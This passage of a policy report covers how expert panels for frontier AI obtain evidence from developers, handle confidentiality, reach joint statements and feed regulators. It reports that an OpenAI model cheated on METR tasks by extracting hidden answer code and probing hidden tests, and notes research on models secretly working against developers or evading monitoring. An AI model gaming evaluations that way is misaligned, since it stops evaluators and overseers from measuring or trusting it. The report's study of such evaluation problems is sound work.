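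These powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, and within a month the AI Office had used its power to demand information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reported that the Office sent two sets of binding requests on 29 August. In one set, it asked developers about safety, security and outside evaluations. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about their training data and copyright.

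Before August, the Commission was in a weaker position than the British institute, even though the institute has no legal powers. In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model. But after four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model, the Commission could not say whether it would get access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The British institute had already tested Mythos. The AI Office's new powers mean it no longer has to wait for a firm to offer access, but they do not give it experience of working with firms, which may prefer testers they know.

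The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, KIRO 7 reported. This could help the panel with the third step, because an employee who knows a record exists can tell the regulator what to ask for.

### Access by agreement

Because the British institute and CAISI depend on firms' consent, a firm that has agreed to cooperate can still withhold its internal records, deliver a model two days before release or stop taking part. A government can also interrupt access that a firm was willing to give, as the Trump administration's request in September showed.

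Institutes also need to keep some information from the firms. The AI Security Institute wants guarantees that a developer will not log its tests, because a developer that knew the questions could prepare a model for them. When the institute finds a weakness, it has to tell the developer enough to fix it without revealing the whole method.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. Later that month six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. In it they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

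#### Anthropic

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Anthropic would pay for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. Some evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the firms they assess. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it still has an interest in keeping the joint business.

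The arrangement with METR is stronger. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. It adds that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

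Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is setting up. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons on those terms.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first large test of the METR arrangement. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. This reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would be valuable to a competitor. But readers who disagree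 with METR's conclusions cannot examine the redacted evidence, much of which METR said had several plausible interpretations.

#### OpenAI

In November, OpenAI announced Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can get source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the EU panel, co-founded Apollo, so the Commission may need to consider whether he can advise on OpenAI's models.

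Apollo published some of its terms with OpenAI, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

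Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but argued it did not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

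The rule about employees is the most worrying of these limits. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, an employee who has read about the dismissals may hesitate to contact an assessor, especially if the company will find out.

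Evaluators also restrain themselves, and readers cannot detect such restraint by counting redactions. METR was unusually frank about its own in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), writing that it relied on good working relationships with companies and that this had affected how it designed the project. It offered firms a "silent exit", challenged redactions only when it had a strong case, and in some cases refrained from making an unflattering claim.

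An advisory panel should treat an embedded evaluator's report as valuable evidence but still ask its own questions. The evaluators have probably seen more of the firm than any panel will. Governments could use that knowledge better by requiring firms to let evaluators brief a few panel members in full, including on what they left out of the report.

### Keeping secrets while letting others check

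Scientists normally trust a result more when another team can repeat it. To repeat a test of a frontier model, the second team needs the same model, the same test and often the same confidential settings. Firms also replace models quickly, so the version a panel assessed may be unavailable a year later. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep stable access to a model even after the firm has updated it.

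One workable compromise is a cleared subpanel, in which a few members pass security checks, read everything and tell their colleagues whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The American government has used a version of this since 1960 through JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise it on secret defence questions. The EU panel's rapporteur and two contributors nearly form such a subpanel, but five or six people would be safer, including at least one who doubted the conclusion at the start. The subpanel could also ask a second team to rerun the most important tests, which would give some of the benefit of public replication while keeping the tests private.

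The rest of the panel and the public need a summary that gives the question, the kind of test, the result, the level of confidence and the main reasons for doubt. It can leave out the prompts and the model's design. Under the European Commission's regulation, the secretariat must publish the panel's opinions unless that would disclose business secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". The second exception is vague enough to cover an opinion that is merely inconvenient. If members write the public summary alongside the full opinion, officials will have less reason to withhold everything because of one sensitive paragraph.

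A public record of what the panel withheld, and why, would make both arrangements easier to trust. METR already does much of this. For one review in 2025, it listed the kinds of non-public evidence it had used: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) disclosed that METR had seen five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's November assessment included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

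Records of what was removed can still have gaps. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR acknowledged that some details were removed without a note in the text. A panel should record every removal, however small, including what kind of information was removed, who asked for the removal, why, and whether a conclusion depends on that information. It should also set a date for reconsidering each removal, because secrets about an AI model quickly lose their commercial value as newer models replace it.

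Under the glyphosate rules, a company can ask EFSA to keep something confidential, but EFSA decides. The embedded programmes mostly leave that decision to the firms. Anthropic and OpenAI can each ask for evidence to be removed from a report about themselves, and the evaluator can do little more than object. An independent official with access to the full text could decide such disputes. Firms would reasonably worry that the official might not understand which technical details matter to a competitor, so they should be able to explain their case and appeal before publication.

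### What institutes can share with one another

The Network's members agreed at their first meeting to share research, test results and technical tools "as appropriate". *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes how to apply that to the British and American institutes, which are closest to the leading developers. It recommends that they share information by default if it does not belong to a company and a leak would not help someone build or misuse a more capable model.

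| Share by default | Decide case by case | Do not share with the whole Network by default |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for evaluation and risk management | Detailed test methods, including elicitation | Results before a model's release |
| Testing software | Test results after a model's release | Access to an unreleased model |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Early research findings | Model weights, private data and other trade secrets |
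| Lessons about running an institute | Forecasts of risks and capabilities | Detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI firms |

Thurnherr's caution is practical because an institute that passes on a firm's secrets may lose that firm's cooperation, and if cooperation is voluntary, the institute cannot force the firm to resume it. She also warned that if every institute used the same methods, they could all make the same mistake.

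Under this scheme, most of the Network would normally get pre-release results too late for governments to use them to warn their hospitals and banks. Thurnherr allowed for sharing sensitive information with one trusted ally at a time, but that helps only countries that have such an ally. She also expected the scheme to need revision if the institutes gained the power to compel firms to share information.

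The EU now has the legal power to obtain firms' documents, but it cannot freely share them. A rapporteur who reads a firm's records for the Scientific Panel has promised to use them only for the stated purpose, so sending them to the institute in Tokyo or Nairobi would break that promise. The EU may therefore be one of the members least free to share such documents, even though it has the strongest legal claim to them.

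Institutes could avoid part of this problem by agreeing with firms before testing starts on a brief notice to send to all ten members. The notice might state only that a model has exceeded an agreed level of ability in cyberattacks, when the firm plans to release it, and which safeguards the institute has not yet checked. A foreign government would learn enough to prepare without the firm having to reveal how it built the model.

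## How experts reach a joint statement

After reading the evidence, members of an advisory body have to turn their separate judgements into one statement. They can negotiate a text, vote, or give estimates for someone else to combine. The same 20 opinions can produce a vague sentence, a vote of 12 to 8, or a range of numbers, depending on the method.

### Drafting until nobody objects

Most synthesis reports come from negotiated drafting. A lead author writes a passage, colleagues comment, the lead author revises it, and the chair asks whether anyone still objects. If nobody does, the group has a consensus, although some members may merely tolerate the wording. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) says the IPCC's scientists work this way, meeting repeatedly and arguing at length without voting.

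This method produces a single text that carries the whole group's authority. It works well when the evidence is strong enough for members to persuade one another. When it isn't, they tend to agree on vague wording. Suppose one member puts the chance that a model can evade its developer's monitoring at 2 per cent and another puts it at 30 per cent. Both can accept a sentence saying that evasion "cannot be ruled out", but a minister who reads it learns neither estimate. The method also rewards stubbornness, because a member who is willing to delay the report can win changes that a more obliging colleague cannot.

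In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Few experts would object, since this covers almost every outcome, but it may also be the honest answer. To give policymakers something more specific, they added scenarios and forecasts based on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

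Bommasani argued that the report can record existing agreement among AI researchers, but that the field has no established process for reaching agreement. Writing before the UN Panel existed, he wanted NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to try to provide one. He conceded that the conference depends heavily on industry funding.

### Approval by governments, line by line

The IPCC adds a stage in which governments approve its summary for policymakers. The scientists draft the summary and governments send written comments. Delegates then meet the scientists for about a week and go through the text sentence by sentence. Any delegation may ask for a change, and the scientists check that the new wording still agrees with the full report. Smaller groups work on disputed passages separately. A sentence passes when no government objects. If governments cannot agree, a country may have its differing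 view recorded.

The scientists can block false statements that governments try to insert, but cannot easily prevent the deletion of true ones. In April 2014 Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead a chapter on international cooperation, watched delegates in Berlin cut nearly three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject. He complained in an open letter that any text that made even one government uncomfortable had to be removed. The chapter itself was not cut, but far fewer people read the chapters than the summary.

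Before the UN Panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a way to involve governments without giving each one a veto. An advisory council could amend the panel's report if two-thirds of its members agreed. The council would aim to approve the final text by consensus, but a two-thirds majority would be enough, and the report would include notes of dissent. Two-thirds of the council could still add a mistake to the report, unless the scientists could reject amendments that contradict the evidence. The General Assembly did not adopt this plan.

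### Majority votes

Members of the FDA's advisory committees do not have to agree. They vote yes or no, or abstain, and then each member states their vote and may explain it. This gives the agency a vote count and reasons from both sides. The FDA publishes a full transcript.

Votes make disagreement visible, but they can turn a complicated judgement into a contest. Robert Califf, who led the FDA until January 2025, objected to what he called "gladiator votes". *FDA Advisory Committees* (2024), published in the consumer group Public Citizen's Worst Pills, Best Pills, argued for keeping votes. Public Citizen has the better argument, provided that the agency also reads members' explanations of their votes. Without a vote, officials can present whichever remarks suit them as the committee's view.

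A majority can be more reliable than any of its members if they judge independently. Suppose nine members each have a 70 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The chance that at least five are right is

P = Σ C(9, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k), for k from 5 to 9,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of nine. The answer is about 90 per cent. Now suppose that four members always copy the first speaker. Those five votes decide every question, so the committee is right only when the first speaker is, which is 70 per cent of the time. The other four members might as well have stayed at home. Even if only three copy, accuracy falls to about 75 per cent.

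Real experts are never fully independent, because they have read the same papers and trained in the same departments. If a standard test overlooks a dangerous ability, all nine may make the same mistake without copying one another. Taking the majority view also makes error more likely when members are more often wrong than right.

### What changed when FDA committees voted together

Until mid-2007, members of the FDA's drug committees voted aloud, one after another. In 1999 a committee considered Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker, Merck, withdrew five years later. When the chairman asked a Dr Katona to begin, Katona replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

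Newham and Midjord (2021), who quote the exchange in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, studied how much early votes influenced later ones, using 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. In August 2007, members began voting simultaneously, at first by raising their hands and later with electronic buttons. Before the change, 48 per cent of the questions ended in a unanimous vote, compared with 29 per cent afterwards.

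Members might also agree because a drug is obviously good, so Newham and Midjord built a statistical model to separate agreement from copying. In the model, each member forms a private impression of the drug, and some also consider the votes they have heard. The model used simultaneous votes to establish how members behave when they have nobody to copy. About half of members took earlier votes into account, but only about 9 per cent of sequential votes were "herd votes", meaning that the member would otherwise have voted the other way. Members who considered their colleagues' votes often agreed with them anyway. Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to take earlier votes into account (55 per cent compared with 38 per cent).

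*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016, offers a different explanation: members who know they will not hear anyone else's vote have more reason to question their colleagues beforehand. After the change, members spoke for more equal amounts of time, and the share of questions they addressed to one another by name rose from 8 to 9.9 per cent. After adjusting for differences between meetings, the researchers estimated that the chance of a unanimous vote fell from 44.5 to 32.1 per cent. More than half of the fall was linked to broader discussions, measured by how widely the words spoken varied in meaning.

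The researchers also checked what happened to drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved. Under the old system, six of 70 (8.6 per cent) later left the market for reasons of safety or effectiveness, compared with five of 145 (3.4 per cent) under the new one. The FDA later added a boxed warning, its most serious kind, to 14 of 43 drugs approved without one under the old system and to six of 68 under the new. Problems have had less time to emerge with the newer drugs. When the researchers allowed for this, the fall in boxed warnings remained statistically significant, but the fall in withdrawals did not.

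This evidence is encouraging but weaker than an experiment. All the committees in the study changed at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period. Difficult drugs might also cause both broader discussions and divided votes. The date of the change may be less clear for medical devices, since *Blind Voting and PMA Advisory Panels* (Gibbs and Gibbs, 2018) places the device panels' move to simultaneous blind voting in 2010.

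The two studies also explain the fall in unanimity differently. Newham and Midjord's model does not account for better discussion before the vote, so its estimate of the reduction in copying may include some of that effect. Simultaneous voting is worth adopting under either explanation because it takes almost no extra money or effort.

The FDA also made the change because it worried that comments made during a vote could alter the meaning of the question (Urfalino and Costa, *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, 2010). If one member said yes on condition that the label carried a warning, the next might then be answering about a drug with that label. Members now answer first and add their conditions afterwards. *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2015) argues that people had underestimated the effect of ending oral votes. If this is right,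 some of the change that the other studies attribute to voting order may come from asking everyone the same question.

Voting in turn gives later voters more information, but they may also have selfish reasons to agree with earlier ones. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of economic theory, describes a "sharing-the-blame" effect, in which experts copy others to protect their reputations, because being wrong with others looks less incompetent than being wrong alone. Adding better experts can make this worse, according to research cited in *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries* (2020). An AI panel therefore has good reason to hear from its most eminent member last.

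*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a study of an FDA panel on heart devices, found that members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. The study included only meetings with divided votes, so it cannot show how often speaking order produced unanimity. A chair can reduce the influence of speaking order by collecting short written opinions before the discussion and drawing lots for who speaks first.

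### Anonymous rounds

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. It keeps experts from knowing who holds which view. An organiser sends each expert the same questions, collects the answers and returns a summary that gives the reasons but no names. The experts may then revise their answers. The organiser repeats this until the answers change little between rounds, often after two or three, and then publishes the median (the middle answer), the spread and the main reasons.

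For example, five experts might estimate that a model can handle software tasks lasting 8, 10, 12, 40 and 200 hours, a median of 12. The expert who answered 200 explains that the testers gave the model too small a computing budget. The other four find this partly convincing and raise their estimates, so the second-round answers are 10, 12, 20, 60 and 200, with a median of 20. In a meeting, the experts might have judged the same argument by the seniority or fame of the person making it.

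The typical failure is false agreement. Some experts move towards the median only because it is the median, and the narrower spread then looks like new knowledge. The organiser also has a lot of influence over the result, since a poor summary of the 200-hour argument would have left the median at 12. Publishing the first-round answers beside the final ones helps readers see how far the group moved and judge whether the reasons justify the change.

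### Weighting experts by their record

The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that gives more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well. Besides the real questions, the organiser asks test questions whose answers the organiser knows, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three values that they believe the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time.

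Calibration measures how well an expert's record fits those percentages. If s is the share of true answers that fell into a bin and p is the expected share, the organiser calculates

D = Σ s × ln(s/p)

over the four bins. D is zero when the fit is perfect. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a fit at least this poor by chance. For N test questions, the organiser finds it by comparing 2N × D with a standard statistical curve, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

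Informativeness measures how much an expert narrows down the answer. The organiser sets a range wide enough for everyone's answers and calculates

I = Σ p × ln(p/r),

where r is the share of the range that each bin takes up. If the range is 0 to 100 hours, an expert who answers 10, 20 and 40 scores 0.88. One who answers 5, 50 and 95 scores zero, having said nothing that the range did not already imply. The organiser averages these scores over the questions.

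An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their informativeness score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The organiser then scales the weights so that they add up to 100 per cent. Here is an invented example with 20 test questions and a cut-off of 0.05.

| Expert | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
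| A | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.620 | 1.0 | 0.620 | 61% |
| B | 3, 8, 7, 2 | 0.266 | 1.5 | 0.399 | 39% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 3.0 | 0.0003 | 0 |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but 10 of the 20 true answers fell outside them, when only two should have. Suppose the real question is whether a model can complete tasks longer than 40 hours, and the experts' answers imply chances of 10, 30 and 90 per cent. A simple average would be 43 per cent. Cooke's method produces 18 per cent because it gives C's answer no weight.

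The weights depend on the quality of the test questions. An organiser could ask AI experts to predict how a recent model did on an unpublished cybersecurity test, which is close to what a panel might ask about the next model. But nobody has known answers to questions about AI systems permanently escaping human control, so an expert's record on cybersecurity tests might be a poor guide to their judgement on that subject. Experts may also resent being scored, especially since many of them fail.

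### Whether consensus hides extreme risks

A well-known complaint against scientific consensus concerns the IPCC's projections of sea level rise. In 2001 the IPCC projected a rise of 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. The range in its 2007 report looked lower, at 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but it left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the scientists did not think that existing models could predict it. They explained this in the summary and warned that larger rises were possible, but many readers remembered 59 centimetres as the upper limit.

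Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in *Science* in 2007 that the search for agreement had kept the most worrying possibility out of the headline figures. They wrote that governments already accepted that the climate was warming and now needed to know the full range of possible outcomes. They wanted assessments to describe where experts disagreed and make more use of other evidence, including formal surveys of expert judgement.

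Keynyn Brysse and colleagues, including Oppenheimer, made a broader claim in *Global Environmental Change* in 2013. They compared past projections with later observations and concluded that climate scientists had underestimated changes more often than they had exaggerated them. They called this "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it to scientific norms of restraint and scepticism. They did not choose their cases, which included sea level and Arctic sea ice, at random, so the study cannot show how common the bias is. If restraint is a habit of individual scientists, a panel that votes will have the same problem as one that negotiates.

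The IPCC's later treatment of ice suggests that a consensus body can correct this fault. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber, Oppenheimer, Cooke and two colleagues published a survey of 22 ice-sheet specialists, whose answers they combined using Cooke's weights. It found a sea-level rise of more than two metres by 2100 plausible if the world warmed by about 5°C. Two years later the IPCC's summary kept a lower "likely" range but added that, with very high emissions, a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out. Governments, which approve the summary line by line, accepted that sentence. But the correction took 14 years, which would be far too long for AI.

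Defenders of government approval reply that it gives governments ownership of the text, since they cannot easily disown wording that their officials accepted. In October 2018, for example, governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. At that December's UN climate conference in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the meeting "welcome" the report. Approval had not made them like the findings, but they disputed the verb rather than the findings themselves. Ownership matters most when governments will later negotiate a treaty based on the same facts, and less when a regulator has two weeks to decide about one model.

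### Words for probability

The IPCC tries to keep agreed wording from becoming vague by giving certain words fixed meanings. Its main terms for likelihood are:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate scale, from very low to very high, describes confidence in a finding. Scientists choose the level by considering how much good evidence they have and how well it agrees. Confidence is easy to confuse with likelihood, but a person who has examined a coin carefully can have very high confidence that heads is about as likely as not.

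Readers often misunderstand the likelihood terms. David Budescu and colleagues gave 223 volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. The answers varied widely and were generally less extreme than the IPCC intended (*Psychological Science*, 2009). Many took "very likely" to mean well below 90 per cent. Budescu's team found the same pattern in a later study of 24 countries and 17 languages (*Nature Climate Change*, 2014). In both studies, people understood the terms better when the sentence also gave the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90 per cent)".

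A minister's scientific staff might do better than the volunteers, who were members of the public reading isolated sentences, but printing the numbers takes up little space. The UN Panel could start with the summary of its preliminary report, in which the United Nations warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Readers cannot tell whether "may" means a 1 per cent chance or a 60 per cent chance. If the members could not agree on a number, giving a range or noting their disagreement would be more useful than writing "may".

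### How much dissent the AI reports show

The UN Panel's mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreement. Its preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and a disclaimer says that members need not endorse every point but affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "unanimous"). The contents list includes gaps in the evidence but has no section for members' dissenting views. The disclaimer applies to the whole text, so any of the 40 members could reject any sentence, and readers cannot tell which sentences are in doubt.

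The International AI Safety Report has more detailed rules. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair and secretariat seek consensus among the governments' nominees on the expert advisory panel. If they fail, the chair decides, and nominees who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules cover the interim and first full versions, and the UK government (2025) confirmed that the full version followed them. In July 2025, during work on the second edition, its web page on the *International AI Safety Report* still offered nominees the option of having their disagreement noted.

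The rules give this right to the nominees but give the report's writers no equivalent. A writer who thinks a chapter understates a risk has to persuade the chair or accept the text. For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues noted that the nominees had given "technical feedback only", and that the text did not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, including the chair. That edition's contents list has no appendix for differing views.

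The clearest dissent on record is the Irish nominee's objection to the "excessively negative" tone of the interim version. It is useful because readers can see who objected and to what. But a regulator would learn more from a note in which a member gave a different probability for a particular risk, with reasons, than from an objection to tone.

Both reports describe disagreement and uncertainty in the wider field, and the British rules require it, but this doesn't show where the people responsible for each report disagree. Such a description may give equal space to a view held by half the writers and one held by none of them. The two bodies could easily solve this by asking members to rate each main finding anonymously and publishing the counts. If 36 of the UN Panel's 40 members accepted one finding and 22 accepted another, governments would know which to rely on.

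### One model, three measurements

A dispute over an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows what these methods can and cannot settle. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

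METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its interim submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that determined its score.

The estimate depends on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheats. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if METR counts cheating as failure, 50 per cent if it discards the four cheating attempts, and 70 per cent if it counts cheating as success. METR's real results were much further apart.

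| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It concluded from other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR wrote that the review had not changed its conclusions.

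A panel of nine might have to publish a figure even though four members want to count cheating as failure, two want to discard it and three want to count it as success.

| Method | What the panel would probably publish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting until nobody objects | The result depends on how cheating is scored, and no estimate is robust | True, but gives a minister no number |
| Line-by-line approval | The same sentence, if no government objects to it | Governments may delete whichever figures embarrass them |
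| Majority vote | No figure, because each option loses: 5–4, 7–2 and 6–3 | The result depends on how the chair words the question |
| Delphi | A median of 71 hours, if nobody changes their mind | Only two of the nine members favour it |
| Cooke's method | A weighted range for each way of scoring | The weights cannot show which way is right |

The Delphi result of 71 hours is the most misleading because it combines answers to different questions but looks like a compromise between estimates of the same quantity. Members who count cheating as failure want to know how long a task someone can give the model and expect honest work, while those who count it as success want to know how often the model gets a passing score by any means. The second measure partly reflects how well METR protected its tests, and an ordinary programming job has no hidden answer key to steal. A security agency might still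 care about the model's skill at finding one.

Members who want to discard the attempts in which the model cheated are closer to asking what it could have done without cheating. That question has a factual answer, but discarding attempts is a poor way to find it. When METR did this, it lost all its data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs from 13 hours to more than a year. Testers could learn more by repairing the tasks and rerunning them with clearer instructions, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

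The panel should therefore ask the regulator which question it needs answered before anyone gives an estimate. If the regulator wants to know about honest work, the members can use Delphi or Cooke's method to judge how far off 11.3 hours might be. If the regulator cannot choose, the panel should publish all three figures and explain what each one measures, rather than vote between them, because a vote would show only which question most members found more interesting.

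## How regulators take up the advice

Once experts have agreed on a statement, the regulator can follow it, depart from it and give reasons, or ignore it. The law sometimes narrows that choice. A country that sets a stricter limit on a food additive than the international one may have to defend its limit before trade judges, whereas governments do not have to reply to the UN Panel.

### Five kinds of legal link

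| Legal link | Example | What the recipient must do | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to respond | UN Panel | Nothing | Ignore the report |
| Duty to consider | US reactor safeguards committee | Obtain a public report before licensing a power reactor | License the reactor anyway |
| Duty to explain departures | European Medicines Agency | Give detailed reasons for a different decision | Decide differently |
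| Advice that triggers a procedure | EU Scientific Panel's qualified alert | Evaluate the alert and decide whether to act | Close the alert |
| Advice adopted by reference in law | International food standards | Justify stricter rules with science | Keep the rules and accept trade penalties |

The UN Panel published its brief on the loss of human control on 21 September 2026. Guterres endorsed it that day, and 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The countries can hardly have negotiated the declaration in response to the brief, which came out the same day. In his address to the General Assembly, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulation, as El Cronista's *UN* reported. Neither he nor the 22 countries were required to respond to the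 panel's evidence.

A regulator with a duty to consider advice must get it before deciding. Congress imposed this duty on the US Atomic Energy Commission after a dispute with its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. In 1956 the committee's members told the commission that they lacked evidence that a company could safely run a new type of reactor near Detroit. The commission approved construction anyway and did not publish the committee's letter. In 1957 Congress required the committee to review every application for a power reactor and made its reports public. Some of the Detroit reactor's fuel melted in 1966, although nobody was hurt.

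The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now licenses reactors, can still overrule the committee, but anyone can see when it does. In May 2025 Trump ordered the commission to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum that the law requires, and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. Only Congress could abolish those reviews entirely.

The European Commission has a stronger duty when it authorises medicines. It must attach a detailed explanation if it departs from the European Medicines Agency's opinion, which it very rarely does. An EU court set a demanding standard for such explanations in 2002. EU ministers had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers gave to animals to speed their growth, although the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to people. Pfizer, the only producer, sued. The court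 upheld the ban, but ruled that an EU institution that disregards its scientists must give reasons at least as scientific as theirs.

International food standards have the most legal force of these examples. The food additives committee and similar expert groups give their findings to Codex Alimentarius, where governments adopt standards. Under a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement in force since 1995, a country can presume that its food rules are lawful if they conform to Codex standards. A country may set stricter rules, but another WTO member can challenge it to justify them scientifically.

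The EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones tested these rules. Codex had adopted limits for several of the hormones in 1995, by 33 votes to 29, and the United States and Canada brought a case against the ban. They won in 1998 because the EU had not based its ban on an adequate risk assessment. The EU kept the ban and accepted American tariffs on about $117 million of its exports a year. Even the strongest link made it more expensive for the EU to ignore the advice but did not force it to comply.

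Giving the standards legal force also made governments fight harder over them. In 2012 Codex adopted limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by 69 votes to 67. The additives committee had judged the drug safe within those limits, but the vote would affect whether countries could block imports of American pork.

### What the FDA does with its committees' votes

Researchers have measured uptake most thoroughly at the FDA, which does not have to follow its committees' votes. Before it approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must either consult a committee or explain why it did not.

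Audrey Zhang and colleagues (*Milbank Quarterly*, 2019) compared FDA advisory committees' recommendations from 2008 to 2015 with what the agency then did. The FDA agreed with its committees about 78 per cent of the time. When it disagreed, it was usually stricter.

Joseph Daval and colleagues studied 409 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2010 to 2021 (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2023). When committees voted on approval, the FDA granted it after 97 per cent of favourable votes but refused it after only 67 per cent of unfavourable ones. The agency therefore appears more lenient than its committees.

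The two findings are easier to reconcile given that Zhang's team also counted votes on other matters, such as safety measures for drugs already on sale. The length of follow-up matters too, because a company whose drug the FDA rejects can return years later with better data and win approval, which only researchers still following the drug will count.

Neither figure shows how much influence the committees had. If the agency and a committee answered yes-or-no questions without communicating, and each was right seven times out of eight, they would both be right in 49 cases out of 64 and both wrong in one. They would therefore agree in 50 cases, or 78 per cent. Zhang's team found the same rate, but in this example the committee has no influence.

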